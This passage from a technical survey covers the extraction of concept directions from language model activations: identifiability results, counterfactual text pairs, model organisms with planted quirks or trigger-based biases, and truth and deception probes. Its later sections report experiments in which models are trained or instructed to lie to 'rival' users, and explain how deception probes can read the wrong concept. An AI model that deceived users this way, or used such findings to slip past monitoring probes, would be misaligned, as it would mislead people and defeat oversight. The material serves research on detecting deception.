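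Their explanation of why averaging works is also informal. They argue that differences in other concepts cancel out over varied questions, leaving a vector parallel to the concept's probe. This holds only if the probes for other concepts are perpendicular to the target concept's probe, which they are not in the two-concept example.

### Grouping prompts by what the model does

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's behaviour as supervision. In its main example, a model is given a short biography and asked whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters, and it answers yes more often for male accountants than for female ones. The biographies therefore fall into four groups according to the probability of a yes. A researcher can find these groups without knowing that occupation and gender explain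 them.

The theory makes two assumptions:

1. The log-odds of any two behaviour groups are a weighted sum of the concept values.
2. Each concept is the only one that distinguishes some pair of groups. For some prompts in the first group, replacing this concept's value with the value from a prompt in the second group changes the behaviour to match the second group. Replacing any other single concept never does.

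In the example, gender distinguishes male accountants from female accountants, and occupation distinguishes male accountants from lawyers.

The method trains a small network to compress the model's final-layer activations into one feature per concept. The first part of the training objective rewards features from which a linear classifier can predict the behaviour group. The second part uses a guessed shift in a single feature for each pair of groups, and searches for a prompt in each group such that the two prompts differ by exactly that shift. Together, the guessed shifts must cover all the features. The method searches for prompts that can serve as counterfactual pairs, so nobody has to write them.

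According to the first theorem, if the first assumption holds and the group probabilities are predicted perfectly, the concepts are determined up to an affine map. This is because comparing each group with one reference group gives an equation between a weighted sum of the learned features and a weighted sum of the true concepts. For d concepts we need d independent equations, and therefore at least d + 1 groups, including the reference group.

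The second theorem adds the second assumption and the second part of the objective. With these, the features match the concepts up to permutation and scaling. The proof adapts the second stage of Ahuja and colleagues' argument for sparse shifts, replacing the shifts with differences between behaviour groups.

This proof does not fully justify the objective, because finding one suitable pair of prompts is not enough to rule out a rotation. Suppose a model refuses requests when harmfulness (c₁) is positive and adds a warning when alarming vocabulary (c₂) is positive, which divides requests into four groups. A 45-degree rotation replaces these concepts with (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2. Requests with concept values (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) differ only in the first rotated feature, and the model refuses only the second request. Requests at (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) differ only in the second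 rotated feature, and only the second request gets a warning. Each rotated feature therefore has a suitable pair, so the rotated features pass the search too.

The proof excludes them by requiring the learned features to satisfy the "never" part of the second assumption, which the objective doesn't check. In practice, Goyal and colleagues try to match each prompt with one of five sampled from the other group. This is stricter than finding one match per pair of groups and may help explain why the method works in their experiments.

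### The biography test

On synthetic data with two or three concepts, the method's MCC was 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without the sparsity constraint. The next test used 20,000 real biographies from Bias in Bios but simulated the behaviour. Goyal and colleagues sorted occupations into three income levels and computed the four behaviour groups from income level and gender. This let them measure how well the method recovered these two concepts from the activations of real models.

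| Activations from | Features trained to reconstruct activations | Features trained to predict behaviour | Prediction plus sparsity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The constraint raised the MCC for all three models, though only modestly for Qwen. For Llama, the disentanglement score rose even more, from 0.05 to 0.86. The features trained only to predict behaviour contained most of the information about gender and income level but mixed the two, as we would expect from the first theorem.

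These results are encouraging, but they come from favourable conditions. The simulated behaviour depended only on the two concepts and followed the assumed pattern of groups. Goyal and colleagues also chose the network's size and other settings using disentanglement scores on validation data, which require true concept labels that someone looking for an unknown concept would not have.

They also compared their features with LlamaScope, a published collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs with 32,000 features retained nearly all the information about the two concepts, but their disentanglement score was at most 0.68. The two features that best predicted behaviour scored at most 0.49 on their own. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick the best feature for each concept, the highest score was 0.76, below the 0.86 of their own method. SAEs with 128,000 features gave similar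 results.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody trained the SAEs to predict this behaviour. It suggests that a general-purpose SAE may divide concepts more finely than a particular question requires. We can't tell from it how much of the advantage comes from the sparsity constraint and how much from training on the biographies.

### The refusal case study

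Goyal and colleagues then applied the method to real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B. They used 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 500 that only look harmful. They used common refusal phrases such as "I cannot" to estimate the probability that the model would refuse each request, then sorted these probabilities into high, medium and low classes. The method learned two features from the activations and these classes, without labels for whether a request was harmful, harmless or only looked harmful.

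In a plot of the two features, the collections form separate clusters. Without the sparsity constraint, requests that only look harmful differ along both axes from harmful requests and from ordinary harmless ones. With the constraint, each of these differences lines up with a single axis. Goyal and colleagues interpret one axis as harmfulness and the other as topic. On this reading, a request that only looks harmful shares its topic with harmful requests but is not itself harmful. The plots for the two models look similar.

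This shows that the activations contain information that separates the three collections, and that refusal probabilities are enough supervision to find it. It is much weaker evidence that the axes represent harmfulness and topic, because the constraint favours features that line up with the axes. We would therefore expect a tidy plot even if the axes represented something else.

With only three clusters, alignment is also easy. An affine map can send any three points that aren't on a line to the corners of a right-angled triangle with two sides along the axes, and it can put any of the three at the right angle. If the harmful cluster were there, one axis would separate it from requests that only look harmful, and the other would separate it from ordinary harmless requests. Both arrangements fit the cluster centres equally well, but they give the axes different meanings. The spread of requests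 within each cluster might favour one arrangement, but the plot has no true concept values to check against.

A fourth collection, made up of harmful requests about innocuous-looking topics, would provide a better test. If the axes really are harmfulness and topic, this collection should fall at the rectangle's fourth corner. The existing collections also come from different sources, so the "topic" axis could instead reflect alarming vocabulary, length or writing style. Rewriting requests to change one of these at a time, as Wang and colleagues did for harmfulness probes, would help show which one the axis reflects.

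Goyal and colleagues say that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify, but they take the refusal results as a sign that it suits natural data. The plot would probably look tidy even if the assumption did not hold, so it offers little support for that conclusion.

Behavioural supervision also has a more basic limit, which is that it can only reveal concepts that affect the chosen behaviour. If a model recognises that a request is harmful but responds as it would to a harmless one, the two requests belong to the same group, and the objective does not encourage the features to separate them. This matters for deception, where the concern is often that a model's behaviour looks normal.

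### Assumptions in place of supervision

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that weak supervision often allows much more general models of how concepts produce data. Methods with less supervision have to assume more. Three lines of work try to get guarantees from ordinary text, each replacing the missing supervision with a different assumption.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) relies on the order of tokens. It assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, and that each concept depends linearly on concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and independent noise. Earlier tokens then act like environments, because they change the distribution of the current concepts. If they change it in enough different ways and the links between concepts are sparse,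 the model with the fewest links recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling.

The method reached an MCC of about 0.9 on synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions, far more than most causal methods can handle. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it performed about as well as ordinary SAEs on standard benchmarks. It also found interpretable links, such as one from "appeals" to "affirmed" in legal texts. But the theoretical guarantee requires the activations to determine all the concept values, so it doesn't cover the main examples, which use 3,072 features for activations with only 768 dimensions.

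*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) assumes causal minimality, which means that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. It treats a high-level concept as a constraint on lower-level ones. For example, "bicycle" requires wheels and a frame in a suitable arrangement. For images, the simplest model is the one with the fewest links between concepts, and for text it is the one with the most compressed set of discrete concept values.

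If the true model is the simplest one, more data can help to find it, but data can't show that this assumption holds. The result also depends on how simplicity is measured. For example, counting changes per pair can lead an SSAE to learn the noise description instead of the true concepts.

The third approach uses next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat concepts as discrete and object to Rajendran and colleagues' modelling of text as continuous. They assume that the model predicts the next token perfectly and that the context almost determines the concepts. The many possible next tokens then act as labels. If these tokens are diverse enough and each one reveals only a little about the concepts, the final-layer activations are approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the possible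 combinations of concept values.

This could help explain why linear probes and steering vectors work, but the unknown linear function can still mix the concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to unmix them by assuming that only a few concepts are present in each context. They apply a sparsity penalty to an approximation of the probabilities instead of to the log-probabilities. A log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present, so pushing log-probabilities towards zero, as SAEs do with their features, would favour concepts being present instead of absent.

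They tested the method on 27 concepts by correlating each with its best-matching feature. The correlations averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SAEs. The method's advantage in classification with few training examples was not statistically significant across 113 datasets, but its features did better on nearly all of eight datasets that differed from the training data.

The true values of the 27 concepts were unknown, so the researchers estimated them with linear classifiers trained on counterfactual pairs. They therefore needed pairs to check the features, although they had learned the features without them. They reused an existing collection because even human annotators find it difficult to write pairs that differ in exactly one concept.

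## Where can pairs of texts come from, and how clean are they?

Subtracting the activations of two texts cancels what they share, so a pair's usefulness depends on how much its maker kept the same. The table compares five sources of pairs. A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Source | Held fixed | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Templates and word swaps | Every word outside the swap | Frequency, grammar and associations of the new words |
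| Edits by people | Whatever the editor takes care to preserve | Tone, emphasis and length |
| Rewrites by a language model | Usually the topic and main content | Spelling, formatting, tone and length |
| Opposed system prompts | The user's question | The role the model plays, its beliefs and the style of its answer |
| Two versions of a model | The entire prompt | The model's weights, and possibly the mixing map |

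A program can create a pair by replacing "he" with "she" and leaving every other word alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that even word swaps, which look like the cleanest source of pairs, change several things at once, because the new words also differ in their statistics and their grammatical links to the rest of the text. The model might respond differently if a researcher instead stated a patient's gender outright, in which case "the effect of gender" would have no single value.

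People can make changes that no template covers, but writing them by hand is slow. For CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, people wrote versions of restaurant reviews that differed in their opinion of one aspect, such as the ambience.

Language models are much cheaper. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) paid about $60 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They told it to change one attribute and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. When a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Some texts also lack the attribute. For example, when GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes twice, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

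### What an unintended change costs

Suppose a language model rewrites requests to raise their harmfulness by 1, and the rewrites also raise alarming vocabulary by 0.4 on average. In the two-concept example, the columns for harmfulness and vocabulary are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The mean difference in activations is therefore (1, 0) + 0.4(1, 1) = (1.4, 0.4), instead of the (1, 0) that changing harmfulness alone would give.

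More pairs do not remove this error. If the change in vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the random error in its average is about 0.1 with 100 pairs and about 0.01 with 10,000, but the average still converges to 0.4 instead of zero.

Steering towards harmfulness also increases alarming vocabulary, and the vocabulary reading becomes c₂ − 0.4c₁, just as if harmfulness caused alarming vocabulary with strength 0.4 and we ignored that effect. We can't tell from the mean differences whether the extra alarming words come from the rewriter's habits or from a causal link between the concepts. If the vocabulary pairs also change harmfulness, the harmfulness reading is wrong too.

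### Rewriting twice

RATE is a method for measuring how an attribute of a response, such as its length, affects the score from a reward model. Developers use reward models to score responses when they train language models. For a response that has the attribute, the method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the response to remove the attribute.
2. It rewrites the result to restore the attribute.
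3. The researcher subtracts the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second and ignores the original.

If a response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. Whether or not the original response had the attribute, both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so both should have features such as corrected spelling.

The proof that this works makes two assumptions. The first is that the unintended features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. The second is that these features' contribution to the score simply adds to the attribute's. The expected contribution of the unintended features is then the same for both scores, so it cancels in the average difference. The remaining error is random and shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

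If activations are linear in the concepts, the second assumption holds for each activation, so we could use the same procedure to estimate a concept's column. The first assumption is more doubtful. The table shows what happens to a harmless request with vocabulary 0 under three kinds of rewriter. The first rewrite makes the request harmful and the second makes it harmless again.

| Effect of each rewrite on vocabulary | Vocabulary after first and second rewrite | First rewrite minus original | First rewrite minus second |
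|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | (1.4, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Adds 0.4 when raising harmfulness, subtracts 0.4 when lowering it | 0.4, 0 | (1.4, 0.4) | (1.4, 0.4) |
| Adds 0.4 every time | 0.4, 0.8 | (1.4, 0.4) | (0.6, −0.4) |

Correcting typos resembles the first row, where rewriting twice removes the error. In the third row, the unintended changes accumulate and the error changes sign. This third-row error has the opposite sign for requests that start out harmful, so averaging over equal numbers of harmful and harmless originals would remove it.

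The second row is the most worrying for safety research. A model that rewrites a request to be more harmful may well use more alarming words, and milder ones when it makes the request harmless again. Neither rewriting twice nor balancing the originals corrects this.

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how much starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, an effect that should be about zero. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6, while its rewrite and the rewrite of that rewrite both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would make the two-point gain look like an effect of the new opening letter, although it came from the corrected spelling. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from unpaired reviews became more negative, but RATE's stayed near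 zero.

In a second test, the researchers measured the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be about zero. Single rewrites did fairly well, but their estimates, unlike RATE's, drifted as the researchers made length and sentiment more correlated in the data.

For reward models in actual use, simple averages also gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did, so some of the apparent preference for long responses may come from the evaluation data. But Reber and colleagues stress that their theorem only gives conditions under which the method works. They still had to read the rewrites to judge whether the rewrites were good enough.

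### Comparing with harmless paraphrases

A model may change its answer after almost any edit. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

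They therefore propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens, because edits that change more tokens have larger effects. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases when 5% of the tokens were paraphrased, and in 14% when 60% were.

With this baseline, they reanalysed a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three medical decisions, two models and five measures of change. Only five results were significant, all for adding colourful language to the smaller model's prompts.

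The baseline can also reveal real effects. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5, which was highly significant even though it rarely changed the model's answer. However, a paraphrase can accidentally alter meaning, which makes the test stricter than intended. Yang and colleagues therefore caution that a non-significant result does not rule out an effect.

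The baseline shows whether a targeted edit does more than an arbitrary edit of the same size, but not which concept is responsible. A harmless paraphrase would barely change harmfulness or alarming vocabulary, so the contaminated difference (1.4, 0.4) would easily exceed the baseline. A better control for this error would raise alarming vocabulary by 0.4 and leave harmfulness unchanged.

### How far can imperfect rewrites mislead?

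Another approach is to vary the unwanted concept on purpose. Shin and Sala (2026) do this in *VoirDire* to improve panels of language models that grade answers. The graders may agree because an answer is good, or because they all give higher grades to long or neatly formatted answers. Shin and Sala therefore change only the presentation of an answer, record how the grades change, and reduce the influence of those changes on the final score.

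In the two-concept example, pairs that change only vocabulary differ by multiples of (1, 1). A probe that ignores this direction must be a multiple of (1, −1), which is the correct probe for harmfulness. Such pairs may be easier to write, since an editor only has to reword a request and keep its purpose. But they must be clean. If making the wording more alarming by 1 also raises harmfulness by 0.1, the difference is (1.1, 1), and the resulting probe outputs c₁ − 0.1c₂.

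Shin and Sala filter their pairs with automatic checks. A rewrite by a language model must keep every number and the same count of negations, add no web addresses, and stay within limits on length and word overlap. These checks do not guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since a rewrite that replaced "bread" with "bomb" in a long enough request could pass.

Their theory bounds the damage from such failures. It treats each difference between paired grades as a sum of the intended change, accidental changes to the quality of the answer, other side effects and random noise. The method multiplies each difference vector by its own transpose, averages the resulting matrices, and takes the leading eigenvectors as the estimated directions of the intended change. The bound depends on three quantities:

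- λ is the strength of the weakest intended direction, as measured by an eigenvalue of the matrix that perfect pairs would give.
- ρ is the size of the error in the matrix due to imperfect rewrites and noise in the grades, even with unlimited pairs.
- ε is the additional error from having only finitely many pairs.

If λ is more than 2(ρ + ε), the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true directions is at most 2(ρ + ε)/λ. ε shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, but Shin and Sala point out that adding more pairs can't remove ρ.

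We can apply the bound to rewrites that always produce the difference (1.4, 0.4) when the true direction is (1, 0). Counting the 1.4 along the true direction as the intended change gives λ = 1.4² = 1.96. The 0.4 perpendicular to it makes ρ about 0.65, and ε is zero because every pair has the same difference. The bound allows an angle of up to 41 degrees, so it is valid but loose, since the actual angle is 16 degrees. Computing ρ required knowing the unintended change, which we would not know for real rewrites.

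The method outperformed every existing way of combining grades on 11 of 12 datasets, reducing the average error by up to 26.8% and raising accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points. On tasks with numerical scores, eight pairs for each kind of edit gave most of the benefit, and gains levelled off between 32 and 64 pairs. Activations may need more pairs because they have thousands of dimensions, while these panels had at most 20 graders.

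### Reusing the sampling noise

A language model chooses each token partly by chance, so two versions of a model can write different texts even if the change between them is irrelevant to the prompt. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) remove this source of difference by reusing the random noise behind an observed text.

A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. One way to sample is to add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to each logit and choose the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. For a given model and prompt, the random numbers fully determine the text.

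The random numbers behind an existing text are unknown, but they must have led the original model to choose each observed token. The algorithm samples numbers that meet this condition at every position, then uses the same numbers to generate text from the changed model.

Suppose the original model gives "Paris" a logit of 2 and "Rome" a logit of 1, and it outputs "Paris". An edit then swaps the two logits. A fresh sample from the edited model would be "Paris" 27% of the time. If we reuse the noise from the original sample, the probability is 37%, because the original output makes it more likely that the noise favoured "Paris".

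This provides the kind of shared noise that Brehmer and colleagues' theorem requires, but only for the sampling of tokens. It also depends on an assumption that data can't test, because other sampling procedures can give each text the same probability as Gumbel sampling does, both before and after an edit, but imply different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues chose Gumbel noise partly because it is simple and has long been used in models of human choice.

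The researchers used the method to look for side effects of supposedly narrow changes to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. The changes included editing one fact with MEMIT, steering towards honesty or a different gender, and training the model to follow instructions. They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue each one, and then generated the counterfactual continuations. A narrow change should have left nearly all of this unrelated text unchanged.

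MEMIT had the smallest side effects, but its counterfactuals still differed from the originals by 10 to 15% in edit distance, a measure of how many changes are needed to turn one text into the other. In one example, instruction training changed the text's description of an Egyptian weightlifter to that of a squash player. Edit distance may exaggerate the changes inside the model, because one different token alters the context for every token after it.

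The researchers also examined sentences about the edited facts. One MEMIT edit was supposed to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, only 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit. In one sentence, the museum's founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations in the model. The change to a pope might even be reasonable given the new location, since a museum in Rome is more likely to have been founded by a pope. To decide whether a pair is clean, we have to know which other changes should follow from the intended one.

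Reusing noise does not make an edited prompt cleaner. Yang and colleagues compared the effects of targeted edits with the random variation among repeated answers to an unchanged prompt. The effects exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but in 12 of those 14 they did not exceed the baseline from paraphrasing the prompt.

### Why deceptive intent is hard to vary

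An editor can put a sentence into the past tense or make a review negative, and any reader can check the result. Editing a prompt can't directly set deceptive intent, because that intent is a state of the model reading the prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause false beliefs to achieve something.

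Researchers can make pairs by asking a model the same question under opposed system prompts, such as one that tells it to answer honestly and one that tells it to mislead the user. But the model may treat the second prompt as a request to play a deceptive character, without intending to give anyone a false belief. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts what it said in another context may still be honest.

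Some deceptive behaviour may not involve any strategy. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without considering what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex.

With opposed prompts, the instruction changes in every pair, while intent changes by an unknown amount, possibly zero. The mean difference in activations therefore contains the column for the instruction plus unknown multiples of the columns for role-play, belief and intent. More pairs of the same kind cannot resolve this aliasing. We would need some pairs in which the instruction changes without intent, and others in which intent changes without the instruction.

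Smith and colleagues suggest testing the model in closely related scenarios, for example by varying whether the listener already knows the truth. A model that lies in order to mislead should have less reason to lie to someone who can't be fooled, while a model that lies by reflex would probably lie anyway. These tests can provide better labels, but they require evidence about the model's beliefs in every scenario.

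### Models with a planted behaviour

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known behaviour. We can run the same prompt through the organism and the model it was trained from. The wording is then identical, and we know which behaviour the training was meant to add.

However, training can change the mixing map as well as the concept values. If the ancestor's activations are Ac and the organism's are A′c′, the difference is A(c′ − c) + (A′ − A)c′. The first term is the concept change we want to isolate. The second can be large even if no concept value has changed.

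Minder and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) found such unwanted differences in 33 organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 random texts through each organism and the model it was built from, and averaged the activation differences at the first five tokens. These averages revealed the topic of the training data, although the texts were unrelated to it. For example, the averages for a model trained on false facts about baking pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these clues identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

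If a researcher used such a difference as the direction for a planted behaviour, that direction would partly reflect the topic of the training data. Mixing unrelated text into that data mostly removed the trace but sometimes also weakened the intended behaviour.

Later results on mixing in unrelated data were less encouraging. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 61 model organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then tested several interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk harder for the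 oracle to detect in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

The training method had a large effect even when the behaviour was equally frequent. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models to imitate other models that had the quirks. The oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the trained organisms, but in only 16.3% for their students. Much of what the oracle detects may therefore come from how the quirk was installed. For pairs, this means that two organisms with the same behaviour can differ from their ancestor in different ways.

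Instructing a model to display a quirk was less precise than training it to do so. Szablewski and colleagues found that instructed models displayed their quirks in up to 12.5% of responses to unrelated prompts, compared with at most 1% for trained models.

Organisms can also lose general abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 published organisms with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their chat quality was 85.7% of their ancestor's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a classifier cannot tell it from the ancestor's. The published models had learned by imitating example answers, and retraining them to prefer one answer over another brought both scores much closer to the ancestor's. Averaging an organism's weights with its ancestor's can also bring the two models closer, but too much averaging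 removes the planted behaviour.

The same team trained models with biases in medical reasoning, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. For each bias, they built one set of questions with the triggering feature and an otherwise identical set without it. This suggests a way to make cleaner pairs. Suppose training adds a constant vector b to all activations and another vector s when the trigger is present. The organism's activations then differ from the ancestor's by b + s on questions with the trigger and by b on the others. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves s. This cancels the general effect of training, b, if it is the same on both sets. It also cancels any effect of the trigger that the organism shares with its ancestor.

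The vector s could still represent recognition of the trigger, or a learned reflex that follows it, rather than a motive. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility for well-known models that misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and they conclude that motives and beliefs are about as hard to determine in model organisms as in ordinary models. In model organisms, we know which behaviour the researchers installed, but for a deception detector we need examples in which we also know why the model behaves that way.

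## Do truth and deception probes improve when fitted on several contexts?

Researchers can vary the truth of a statement by writing a false one, but a model's motive for making a statement is harder to vary. Many have therefore trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, or whether the model represents it as false. These probes often fail in new contexts because some other concept was correlated with truth in the training data. Adding contexts can remove the correlation, but only if truth and the other concept differ in some of them.

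### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true. It subtracts the average "yes" activations from every "yes" text and the average "no" activations from every "no" text, to remove the effect of the answer word itself. It then trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "no" text, training minimises the average of

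(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which rules out a probe that always outputs 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

The early results were promising. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When the prompt contained wrong answers, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS accuracy on the same model was still 83.8%.

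A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the objective doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others, satisfies both conditions perfectly. What a probe learns therefore depends on which features are most prominent and easiest for a linear probe to read.

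They showed that this happens in practice by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of texts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods, applied to the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, could no longer distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods learned her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

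Both texts in a pair ended with the same added word. If the activations were linear in the concepts, subtracting one text's activations from the other's would cancel the word's effect. The effect did not cancel, so the activations must also have depended on the combination of the added word and the answer. A feature shared by both texts can therefore survive subtraction when the linear representation hypothesis fails.

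The added word disagreed with the truth on about half of the questions, but without labels, the objective did not favor the truth in those cases. Labels solve that problem only if the training data include questions where the word and the truth disagree.

### Affirmative and negated statements

Probes trained on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" may fail on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) set out to build a lie detector that works on both. They explained the failure with two directions in the activations, one that tracks whether the statement is true and another that tracks roughly whether it would be true without the "not".

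The two directions match on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can read either one or a blend. They are opposite on negated statements, so training on both types separates them, while adding more affirmative statements would not.

### An ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026) studied the same ambiguity in a deception game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

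Let t be the true bit and a the answer the game prescribes, both coded as 1 or −1. Suppose a probe's score is w₁t + w₂a.

| User | Prescribed answer | Probe's score | Ranks cases by truth if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | a = t | (w₁ + w₂)t | w₁ + w₂ > 0 |
| Rival | a = −t | (w₁ − w₂)t | w₁ > w₂ |

A probe that reads only truth has weights (1, 0), and one that reads only the prescribed answer has weights (0, 1). Both are perfect on allies, and so is a blend with weights (0.4, 0.6). But the blend's score for rivals is −0.2t, which ranks every rival case backwards. Truth and the prescribed answer are aliased on ally cases, meaning that their labels are identical, so no amount of ally data can show which one a probe reads.

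Jayabahu measured the probes with the AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B kept receiving rewards for playing the game well until it lied on every rival trial. The code for the answer changed randomly from trial to trial, so the letter the model had to output did not reveal the bit.

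A truth probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The results were similar for other models trained to deceive, and for some only instructed to deceive.

The true bit was still linearly readable despite the score of 0.006, so that score doesn't show that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. Other researchers have reported average AUROCs of about 0.37 for deception probes in difficult settings. Jayabahu claims only that a score below 0.5 doesn't prove that the information is gone, not that aliasing caused those failures.

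A probe fitted on allies does not always reverse on rivals. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. A developer could not have predicted from the ally data whether a probe would reverse.

### Comparing probes across prompts

When a probe is refitted for every new prompt, differences in its scores can come mainly from changes in the probe rather than in the model. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on the ally trials for another wording and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of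 0.080 and the frozen probe had one of 0.986.

Refitting a probe sometimes works better than freezing it. Jayabahu took directions fitted on both allies and rivals in the original game and applied them to a version in which the model had to work out the bit for itself. These frozen directions scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted scores helps show whether a difference comes from the activations or from the fitting.

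### What a perfect score leaves open

The probe fitted on both allies and rivals had 700 training examples, while the one fitted only on allies had roughly 350. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra data. More ally trials might have changed which concept the ally-fitted probe tracked, but the choice would still have been arbitrary.

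The bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In the harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, such as the lengths of two queues. In one Gemma model, a probe fitted on both contexts scored at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests it read something the model had computed. But no model lied reliably in this version, so Jayabahu could not repeat the main experiment with an inferred bit.

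The rival trials rule out a probe that reads only the prescribed answer, but a probe that mixes truth with that answer can still reach an AUROC of 1.000 in both contexts. A perfect score requires only that w₁ be larger than the absolute value of w₂. For example, the blend t + 0.9a ranks all cases correctly, but its scores are ±1.9 for allies and only ±0.1 for rivals, so a little noise would cause errors on the rival trials, where truth and the prescribed answer conflict.

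Fitting on both contexts also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer who has never caught a model deceiving may not have.

### When the instruction predicts the lie

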